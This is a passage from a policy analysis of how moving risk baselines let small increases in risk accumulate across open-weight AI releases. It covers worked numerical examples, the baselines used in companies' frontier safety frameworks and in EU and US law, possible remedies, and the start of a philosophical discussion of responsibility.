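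Developers also compare a model with human performance on the same task and with their own previous model, according to Williams and colleagues. A company's previous model is also a moving baseline, so one company's risk can drift upwards regardless of what its rivals do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this mixture of baselines may give a false sense of safety. They ask how companies could measure risk in a way that stays comparable and also captures accumulation across the industry. They class this as a failure to put agreed ideas into practice rather than a lack of scientific consensus.

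Chen and Alaga reviewed the safety policies of AI developers and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. They make three recommendations:

1. Developers should say whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.
2. They should be more open about the factors that affect risk.
3. They should prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

None of these requires a developer to give up post-AI baselines. The first two would help outsiders notice that total risk is rising, but only the third would reduce it.

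### Two ways the baseline can rise

A moving baseline can rise through many small steps or one large jump. In the first case, every release passes the same rule, but the small increases in risk add up. In the second, one careless developer releases a much more dangerous model, and everyone else then compares their own models with it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for the gradual process in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. It also warns that irresponsible developers might release risky models and so shift the baseline for everybody. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The admission is notable because most of these companies compare their models with what is already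 available when they decide on safeguards.

Williams and colleagues call the gradual process a "boiling frog" dynamic and the sudden one a "race to the bottom".

| | Many small steps | One large jump |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the baseline | A series of releases, each within the rule | One release by a developer that ignores the rule |
| Who does something others would object to | Possibly nobody | One developer |
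| How easy it is to notice | Hard, unless somebody keeps a long record | Easier, from a comparison with the previous best model |
| Likely public reaction | Slow | Faster, according to Williams and colleagues |

The gradual process is harder to stop because no single developer is obviously at fault. A government could in principle pressure one reckless company, but to stop many small steps it would need someone to track the total. Williams and colleagues think the gradual process is especially plausible when no regulator or other body does this.

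Scientists advising governments have raised the same concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives. Those alternatives change as developers publish new models, so the baseline moves unless somebody fixes a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines marginal risk relative to existing models and other technologies, and its chapter on open-weight models warns that increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise, even if each one looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning in their framework for open-weight developers and advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability call for a different release threshold.

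These warnings are based on reasoning, without any measurement of how much total risk has risen in this way. Williams and colleagues describe the sudden process only as possible and the gradual one as plausible.

A baseline can move before anyone releases a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether a company should include in its baseline the models it expects competitors to publish. If companies do, each may act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

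### Nine releases under a 5% rule

An example with invented numbers shows how the small steps add up. Suppose that developers agree on a rule that each release may carry up to 5% more risk than the riskiest open model so far. Let the riskiest open model at the start have a risk of 1. If every developer uses the full allowance, the risk of the riskiest open model after n releases is

Rₙ = 1.05ⁿ

Suppose also that society can tolerate at most 1.5 times the starting risk.

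| Release | Risk relative to the start | Passes the 5% rule? | Below the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.16 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.22 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 1.28 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 1.34 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1.41 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 1.48 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 1.55 | Yes | No |

All nine releases pass the 5% rule, but the ninth is above the limit, so a developer that measured it against the fixed starting point would refuse to publish it. Under the 5% rule, the risk keeps rising and has more than doubled after 15 releases.

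A stricter allowance delays the problem without solving it. With steps of g per release, the risk passes a limit L once

n > ln L ÷ ln(1 + g)

If the limit is 1.5 times the original risk, increases of 10% per release pass it at the fifth release, increases of 2.5% at the seventeenth and increases of 1% at the forty-first. Because the allowance applies to each release, the time this takes also depends on how often developers publish. If they halve the size of each increase and publish twice as often, the risk rises at almost the same speed.

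*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The distinction also affects the ratchet. If the starting risk is 1, the first 5% step adds 0.05 and the ninth adds 0.074, because the baseline has grown. If the rule instead allowed an absolute increase of 0.05 each time, the risk would reach 1.5 at the tenth release and pass it at the eleventh, only two releases later than under the percentage rule.

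One careless developer can use up most of the allowance at once. Suppose the first release follows the rule and reaches a risk of 1.05, but the next developer ignores the rule and publishes a model at 1.40. The two developers after that follow the rule, which lets them publish models at 1.47 and then 1.54. The risk now passes the limit at the fourth release instead of the ninth, although three of the four developers followed the rule.

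A rule that allows no increase in risk prevents this accumulation only if developers can measure risk accurately. Suppose every developer tries to match the riskiest open model exactly, but the new model's risk is 5% too high half the time and 5% too low the other half. A less risky model leaves the baseline unchanged because the older model is still public, while a riskier one becomes the new baseline. After 18 releases, about nine will have been too high, and the baseline will be about 1.55 times its original level. Bias makes this worse, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can lead companies to overestimate how effective their safety measures are.

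The example treats total risk as the risk of the most dangerous model. This makes sense if every misuser picks the best model available, but in accidents each model harms its own users. If all ten models, including the first, kept equal numbers of users and their harms added up, the total risk would be about 12.6 times that of the first model alone. A rule based only on the riskiest model would miss most of that growth.

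### How large the steps were in 2026

Recent hacking scores have risen in steps much larger than 5%. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on software flaws, the published scores of four open-weight models rose as follows.

| Model | Score | Increase over the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 69% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 37% |

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro in November, so the score roughly tripled in under five months. These steps are not small, but their sizes are only approximate, because the first two scores come from tests by the UK and US institutes and the last two from Moonshot's comparison table. Doubling a test score may also mean much more or much less than double the expected harm.

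Moonshot's decision on K3.1 Pro looks more like the sudden process than the gradual one. K3.1 Pro was a very large advance on the company's previous model, K3, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was already available and scored slightly higher on Moonshot's hacking test. There is no sign that DeepSeek broke any agreed rule, but its release made a model much more capable at hacking than K3 acceptable under Moonshot's standard.

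### The costs of a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline would catch both processes, but it has problems. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers couldn't sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. The Forum's members would face these problems, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is reasonable. In the example, the limit lets the ninth developer increase the risk by only 1.5% over the eighth model. After that, no developer can publish anything riskier, however useful it is.

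The Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If better defences cut the harm from every model by a fifth, the ninth release would leave the world at 1.55 × 0.8 = 1.24 times the starting risk, well below the limit. A developer who compares only the models would still refuse the release. Tse and colleagues allow for this by weighing a model's dangers against societal resilience, or how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. The same model can therefore be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another. This makes sense, but somebody has to show that defences have improved, and a developer who wants to publish has a motive to assume they have.

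Other industries often set limits that don't depend on what competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers rarely have such numbers. Williams and colleagues explain that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare and the evidence is thin, while comparisons between models are easier. That is a good reason to measure differences in risk, but it doesn't determine the baseline. Developers could also compare a new model with the tools of 2023.

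European transport regulation uses a French principle called GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators apply it accurately, the standard can only become stricter, because each safer system becomes the new state of the art. The baseline for releasing an open model, by contrast, is the most dangerous model already available, so a more dangerous release raises the accepted level of risk and a safer one doesn't lower it.

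The baseline can also affect how carefully a developer checks a model. Tse and colleagues propose intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. As closed models improve, a model of the same capability moves from the first group to the last, so it gets less scrutiny even though it is no less dangerous. As a safeguard, their framework also says developers should suspend any release that crosses a fixed red line for hacking, biological threats or other dangers. Like the limit of 1.5 in the example, these red lines don't move when other developers publish.

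The Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise to keep their safety standards as strict as the prevailing ones and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company from going below the current standard, but the standard itself could still slip. If one developer lowered it, the others could follow without breaking their promise.

### If another developer would publish anyway

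The ratchet example seems to support the ninth developer withholding its model only if nobody else is about to publish an equivalent one. Otherwise, the developer's refusal would make little difference, because the risk would reach 1.55 anyway.

How much the refusal achieves depends on how likely a replacement is and how soon it would come. Let a be the yearly risk that the ninth model adds, q the chance that another developer publishes an equivalent, and d the delay in years. The risk that the refusal avoids in the first year is

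a × [(1 − q) + q × d]

Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would publish an equivalent model six weeks later, about the time between the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Refusing to release the ninth model would then avoid about 20% of the risk it would have added that year. Nearly half of that reduction comes from the 10% chance that nobody else would have published an equivalent. If a replacement were certain to arrive after six weeks, refusing would avoid about 12%.

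The critique of moving baselines is therefore stronger as an objection to a shared rule than to a single decision. If every developer kept to the fixed limit, the riskiest open model would stay at 1.48. If only one did and the others followed the 5% rule, the risk would still reach 1.55, a little later. A rule can be bad for everyone to follow even though each developer who follows it adds little risk, but that doesn't mean the ninth developer would do much good by breaking with it alone.

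The ninth release adds 0.074 to the starting risk, compared with 0.070 for the eighth. If harm rises smoothly, there is no more reason to refuse the ninth release than the eighth. The limit matters if something changes at around that level, for example if defences can cope with 1.5 times the starting risk but not much more. It can also be useful as a point at which developers have agreed to stop.

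However, the chance that another developer will publish a comparable model depends partly on the rule that developers follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a scenario in which each company counts on its competitors being reckless. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each would publish only if it expected the other to. If both expect it, both publish, and each can point to the other as proof that its own decision changed nothing. If both used a fixed baseline, neither would publish. Unlike a developer who points to a model that people can already download, one who says that someone else will publish anyway is making a forecast, and should have evidence for it, such as an announced release date or a rival's record of publishing models of this kind.

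### The forum exchange about two and three developers

A post on the forum LessWrong makes a similar argument about companies that build the most advanced AI, though not about open weights specifically. It objects to using marginal risk as an excuse for dangerous behaviour. The post argues that there are only three to ten such companies, so the risk that one of them adds should be roughly three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

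The post also describes a version of the ratchet. A company that finds its marginal risk too large can increase risk at the same pace in smaller steps, so that each step looks acceptable. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. The writer suggests that a rule could limit the rate of increase instead, but says that nobody has proposed one.

A commenter replied that the first developer adds most of the risk. In the commenter's example, each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, an AI able to kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then, and everything depends on whether the first such system is safe. With n developers, the chance of disaster is

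0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The commenter gave the figures for two and three developers, and the first row follows from the same assumptions. The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. The post's writer accepted that the original calculation was too simple, and noted that it is more accurate when the risk is smaller. For example, if each developer had only a 1% chance of building such a system, the chance of disaster would be about 1.8% with two developers and 2.7% with three, so the third would account for almost exactly a third of the total.

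The writer added that the risks are probably correlated because developers use similar technology, and that this correlation also reduces how much risk each further developer adds. The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out the chance that developers will coordinate, and that each extra developer makes it more likely that someone will break an agreement.

The commenter's reasoning supports the view that a second release adds little when the models are equally dangerous and one of them is enough to cause the harm. It applies less to the ratchet, because all the developers in the commenter's example pose the same danger, while each model in the nine-release example is more dangerous than the last. Publishing a ninth copy of the first model might add almost nothing, but publishing the ninth model in the series adds 5%. A developer therefore has to know whether its model is more dangerous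 than any already available.

### What a developer acting alone can do

One developer can't stop risk from accumulating if others are willing to keep releasing riskier models, but some of the increases may come from its own releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models. If it does, a company that publishes three models, each with 5% more risk than the last, can report three increases of 5% even though the total increase is about 16%. The company can avoid this by treating its releases as one decision with a single limit on the total increase in risk. The claim that someone else would have published anyway is weaker here, since it would have to hold for all three models.

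Withholding a model also matters more when it is clearly more dangerous than anything people can download, because the baseline then stays where it is until somebody else catches up. Withholding a model that only matches what is available has no effect on the baseline. A developer that wants to limit the accumulation of risk should therefore put most of its testing into whether its model would raise the baseline, including after outsiders have modified the model.

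A developer that tests its model against the best open one could also compare it with the tools of 2023 and publish both results. It would give up less this way than by withholding the weights, and even if the release goes ahead, outsiders could see how the total increase in risk since 2023 has changed over a year of releases. The comparison with 2023 requires either people who do the task without AI or a saved set of earlier results, and it only works if the tests stay the same from one release to the next.

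Chen and Alaga's third recommendation is harder to carry out with open weights, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards later. Tse and colleagues conclude that if a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Examples include screening synthetic DNA orders and making computer networks harder to break into. Governments and other companies control most of these measures, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* there is little evidence so far about how well they work against AI-related harm. A developer that expects its releases to increase the total risk therefore has to help prepare these defences before it publishes.

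## Which baselines company policies and laws use

A ratchet can work only if developers judge new releases against a baseline that includes earlier ones. Many AI companies explain how they make that comparison in a frontier safety framework, a public document that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it responds when a model has one. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now refer to these frameworks, and some have also set their own baselines. The most important difference here is whether a developer may count other companies' models in the baseline.

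Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their models with other companies' models or allowed for such comparisons. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks.

### Anthropic's three approaches

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured the risk of catastrophic misuse against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, which excluded other companies' models. Williams and colleagues found one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

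In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader clause, which remained in the May 2025 version. If another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. The baseline could therefore change before anyone released a dangerous model. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

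Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. According to the version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now thinks that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates the measures it expects to take regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

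Anthropic can now openly use other companies' models in its justification. It calls this "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Open-weight models fit that description well, since nobody can withdraw them. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to cover four more topics in its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months:

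1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
2. how the comparison affected its assessment
3. what benefits, if any, come from going ahead
4. what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much total risk can rise.

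The same policy uses a fixed baseline in one place. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applies to models that let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". A rival's 2026 model therefore doesn't affect whether a Claude model crosses this threshold, but it can influence what Anthropic does after that.

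Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on how far ahead it is in developing "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety efforts. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless, which is when a moving baseline is most likely to weaken. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

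Critics and supporters disagreed about what Anthropic had given up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong version of that post replies that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is still a massive change.

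GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would create a ratchet in policies as well as in models, because each company would judge its rules against the weakest ones around.

### OpenAI's four conditions

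OpenAI had no rule about competitors in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. Under the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, it doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. But it may change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI set four conditions for this:

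1. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI also promised to share information supporting the claim about its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

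The condition about overall risk turns the no-added-risk argument into a test. To apply it, a company has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk, and Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks don't explain how companies would assess this. The condition about more protective safeguards limits the damage from a single careless developer. Suppose safeguards range from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to 4 but not to 3.

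When the competitor's model is open-weight, a hosted model can easily meet that condition. Users can remove nearly all of an open-weight model's safeguards, so a hosted model with almost any working safeguard would be more protective. The same condition would make it difficult for OpenAI to publish the weights of a High-capability model, because users could remove its safeguards too, leaving it no better protected than the competitor's. The clause therefore offers more justification for loosening the safeguards on a hosted model than for publishing weights. OpenAI didn't need the clause to release gpt-oss, which it had rated below High.

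### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues quote the wording that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon used in 2025.

| Company | Framework | What the company compares its model with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" |
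| Amazon | February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" |

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no rule about other companies. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower rule about security, meaning the protection of weights from theft. It may lower the recommended security level if a model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

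A moving baseline makes more sense for theft than for publication. Anyone able to steal weights from Google probably knows about the open models and can run them, so a thief gains little from a model that is no better. But publishing the same model also reaches people who didn't know about the open models or couldn't run them.

Microsoft explicitly considers open-weight models when it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level, so another company's release can change the model's rating as well as the response to it. Suppose a company rates a model High if it raises people's success at a dangerous task by at least 10 percentage points. In the hypothetical uplift study above, the new model added 11 points over the internet alone and one point over the best open model, so it would be High by the first comparison but not the second. A company that uses the second comparison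 could give equally capable models lower ratings every year as open models improve.

Amazon's term "existing tools" is less clear. Williams and colleagues think it might include other AI models, but Amazon's only example is internet search, which suggests a narrower meaning. The meaning affects real releases because Amazon has published the weights of Ergo, a leading American model. If the term includes open models, Ergo's small or nonexistent lead over its rivals could determine whether it crosses the threshold.

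### Meta's replacement for "uniquely enable"

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the test most favourable to releasing a model when a comparable one is already public. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

Once a comparable open model exists, a later one can hardly be said to uniquely enable an attack. Suppose models A and B can each help a group make a weapon. If either were unavailable, the group would use the other, so neither uniquely enables the attack. Both developers could therefore pass this test, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of their models.

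In April 2026, Meta changed the main test in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which means being a material factor in the outcome. More than one model can meet the new test for the same scenario. The old test still applies in the critical tier, which covers deployments that would uniquely enable a scenario and whose risk Meta can't mitigate.

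At the same time, Meta loosened its restrictions on models rated High or Critical. It replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for High, and "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for Critical. Before deploying either kind of model, Meta must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to its "moderate or lower" level.

Meta's new framework mixes fixed and moving baselines. Meta includes an outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that people can't bring it about using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its scenarios for hacking and fraud compare costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Both baselines are fixed, because new AI models don't change them. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If a comparable open model is already public, such a study could show almost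 no uplift for a scenario that was impossible before AI.

Meta doesn't depend on uplift studies alone. Its first check for hacking is an absolute one. It tests a model on several categories of simple hacking puzzles and measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the result is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model moderate or lower on this risk. If the attempts are independent, 75% over ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt, since

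1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Meta gives harder and more realistic tests to a model that reaches 75% in any category, and provisionally treats the model as High until the tests are finished. Competitors' scores don't affect this result.

Meta is also stricter about open releases, assuming that attackers can train the model further. It trains the model on dangerous skills itself to estimate the upper limit of what it can do. Refusals that attackers can easily remove would therefore do little to lower a model's risk from High to moderate, and Meta would struggle to justify publishing a High model.

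In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented open releases as a way to challenge Chinese open models. Those models may give Meta a commercial or political reason to publish its own, but under the "substantially contribute" test they don't make a dangerous model acceptable.

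### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for open-weight models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues let developers count other companies' models, including closed ones, toward the baseline, but mainly when deciding how thoroughly to test a release.

Closed models often refuse to help misusers, so a baseline that counts them as already available exaggerates what misusers can do today. A developer would get a better estimate by comparing the release with other open models and, separately, with the help that people can actually get from closed ones.

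Tse and colleagues base the decision to publish a model on where people will deploy it, who might misuse it and what it can do after modification. They weigh these factors together against societal resilience and divide models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously trained versions | Publish the weights |
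| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Restrict or stage the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 |
| Red | The model crosses a fixed red line | Suspend the release |

Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can't control who uses the weights or how. Suppose the thresholds were scores of 60 for a hosted model and 45 for an open-weight one (both figures are invented). A company could offer a model that scores 50 through its API but could not publish its weights. If another open model already scored 55, the marginal risk of publishing the new one might be close to zero, but it would still be over the open-weight threshold.

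A developer that follows the framework therefore can't use a comparable open model to justify a release that is too dangerous by this standard. The developer could still miss the danger, because the framework allows lighter tests for models far less capable than the best closed ones.

Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing cumulative trends, but they don't specify how often, who should do it, or how much total risk is too much. They also expect that safety work by the open-source community might justify raising the threshold over time. The framework is a set of recommendations, so Z.ai will decide how strictly to follow it.

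### European and American law

Company safety frameworks now have some legal weight. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. They add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company whose framework lets it lower its safeguards when a competitor does could argue that doing so follows the framework.

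The EU's Code of Practice lets a company skip some independent outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have a completed risk assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code came out, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also have enough information about the reference model, and the company's own model must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks. A dangerous open model therefore can't serve as the reference, even if many people have downloaded it.

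The Code's other comparison is in Commitment 6, which covers protecting weights from theft. A company doesn't have to meet this commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, but a model that only equals the best open one isn't exempt. The baseline changes as better open models are released. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to permit comparison with open models for security, but that it's less clear whether companies may use competitors' models in the same way for other safeguards.

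Tse and colleagues note that the EU also requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk, its term for risk on a very large scale, to evaluate the models, test them against attackers and report serious incidents. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These duties still apply if another developer has already published such a model.

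California's SB 53, from 2025, uses a baseline that excludes foundation models. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law exempts information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Another company's open-weight model therefore doesn't count as an existing public source, though a textbook or website can.

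SB 53's exception covers information, but much of the concern about hacking involves models that carry out attacks themselves. A developer might still argue that its model didn't "materially contribute" to an attack that another open model could have carried out just as well. SB 53 also doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so developers choose and publish their own thresholds.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so a comparable open model should also matter little under New York's definition of catastrophic risk.

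Companies can use one baseline in a voluntary policy and another in a legal document. Anthropic writes that it handles the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to apply parts of its approach to specific regulatory obligations. Whether a model is below a company's risk threshold can therefore depend on which document the company used.

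The US federal government considered a moving baseline earlier, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. The report examined the risks that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other technologies. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Like the findings of Kapoor and colleagues, this advice mainly concerns open weights as a class rather than each further release.

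In 2026 the federal government's CAISI tested leading foreign open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These tests show how a model compares with others, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable. They could still help limit the ratchet, because repeating the same tests on each leading model would build a government record that no single developer controls.

### Remedies for the ratchet

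The rules above suggest four ways to stop small increases in risk from adding up. They need different people to apply them.

| Remedy | How it works | Existing example | Who would have to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Compare every release with the same past state of the world | Anthropic's 2023 comparison for new weapons | Any developer, or lawmakers for all of them |
| Absolute limit | Refuse any release above a set level of danger | The red lines of Tse and colleagues | One developer for its own models, a regulator for everyone's |
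| Cumulative cap | Limit the total increase in risk since a set date | None of the policies above | A body with authority over all major developers |
| Dated review | Reassess total risk at regular intervals and decide whether releases may continue | The periodic review that Tse and colleagues recommend | Developers for their own models, an outside body for the total |

A fixed baseline shows how much the risk has grown but doesn't limit that growth. A developer could report that its model adds 11 percentage points to the 2023 success rate and publish the model anyway. To set a limit, the developer needs to say in advance how large an increase over the baseline it will accept.

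Few companies have clearly stated how much risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and all scored below 25% on defining this limit. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The median framework scored 18% overall and the best, Anthropic's, 34%. These scores predate the 2026 rewrites, but whenever a company hasn't stated a limit, outsiders can't tell whether a comparison with competitors has led it to accept more risk than before.

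An absolute limit also needs a test that keeps measuring the same thing. Meta's 75% rule for simple puzzles is precise, but models may soon pass it routinely, and the rating will then depend on the harder tests. If a company replaces those tests whenever models get better at them, it can loosen the limit without announcing a change. This would be easier to notice if the company published results from both the old and new tests for at least one model.

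A cumulative cap addresses the ratchet most directly, but it's the hardest to apply. Somebody has to measure the total increase in risk across all developers and decide who may use the remaining allowance. If the cap is 50% above the starting risk and earlier releases have used up 48 points, a developer whose model adds 5 points has to wait or make it safer. If the allowance goes to whoever publishes first, developers have a reason to hurry. A national regulator also couldn't enforce the cap on foreign developers, and by late 2026 most of the leading open-weight models came from China.

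Dated reviews are easier to introduce because developers can carry on using a moving baseline between them. Their success depends on how many releases happen before the next review, since nobody can undo those releases. Let L be the highest tolerable risk, g the increase per release and k the number of releases between reviews. To stay within the limit, a reviewer should allow releases to continue only while the current risk is at most

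L ÷ (1 + g)ᵏ

In the earlier example, the risk starts at 1, the limit is 1.5 and each release raises the risk by 5%. If developers publish two such models a month and a reviewer checks the risk every three months, there are six releases between reviews. The reviewer therefore has to stop further releases once the risk is above about 1.12, because six more would take it past 1.5. At the first review, the risk is 1.34, so the reviewer stops them. A reviewer who waited for the risk to pass 1.5 would let releases continue until the second review, when it would be 1.80.

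With monthly reviews, the threshold for stopping is about 1.36. The first three reviews find risks of 1.10, 1.22 and 1.34, so releases continue, and the fourth stops them at 1.48. More frequent reviews therefore allow two more releases and still keep the risk within the limit. This works only if the reviewer can stop every developer. If the reviewer is a developer checking its own releases, Anthropic's three-to-six-month reports can show that the total is rising, but the other developers can keep publishing.

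## Responsibility for harm that others already make possible

Caps and reviews need an authority over all the major developers, and none exists yet, so each developer decides alone. Suppose one of them has checked every premise of the no-added-risk argument and found them all true, so that no attack, accident or later release would turn out differently if it kept its weights private. Publishing can still seem wrong, just as it seems wrong to sell a gun to a murderer who could buy one next door. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, and courts have decided some of them.

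### Glover on acts that make no difference

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover gives the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

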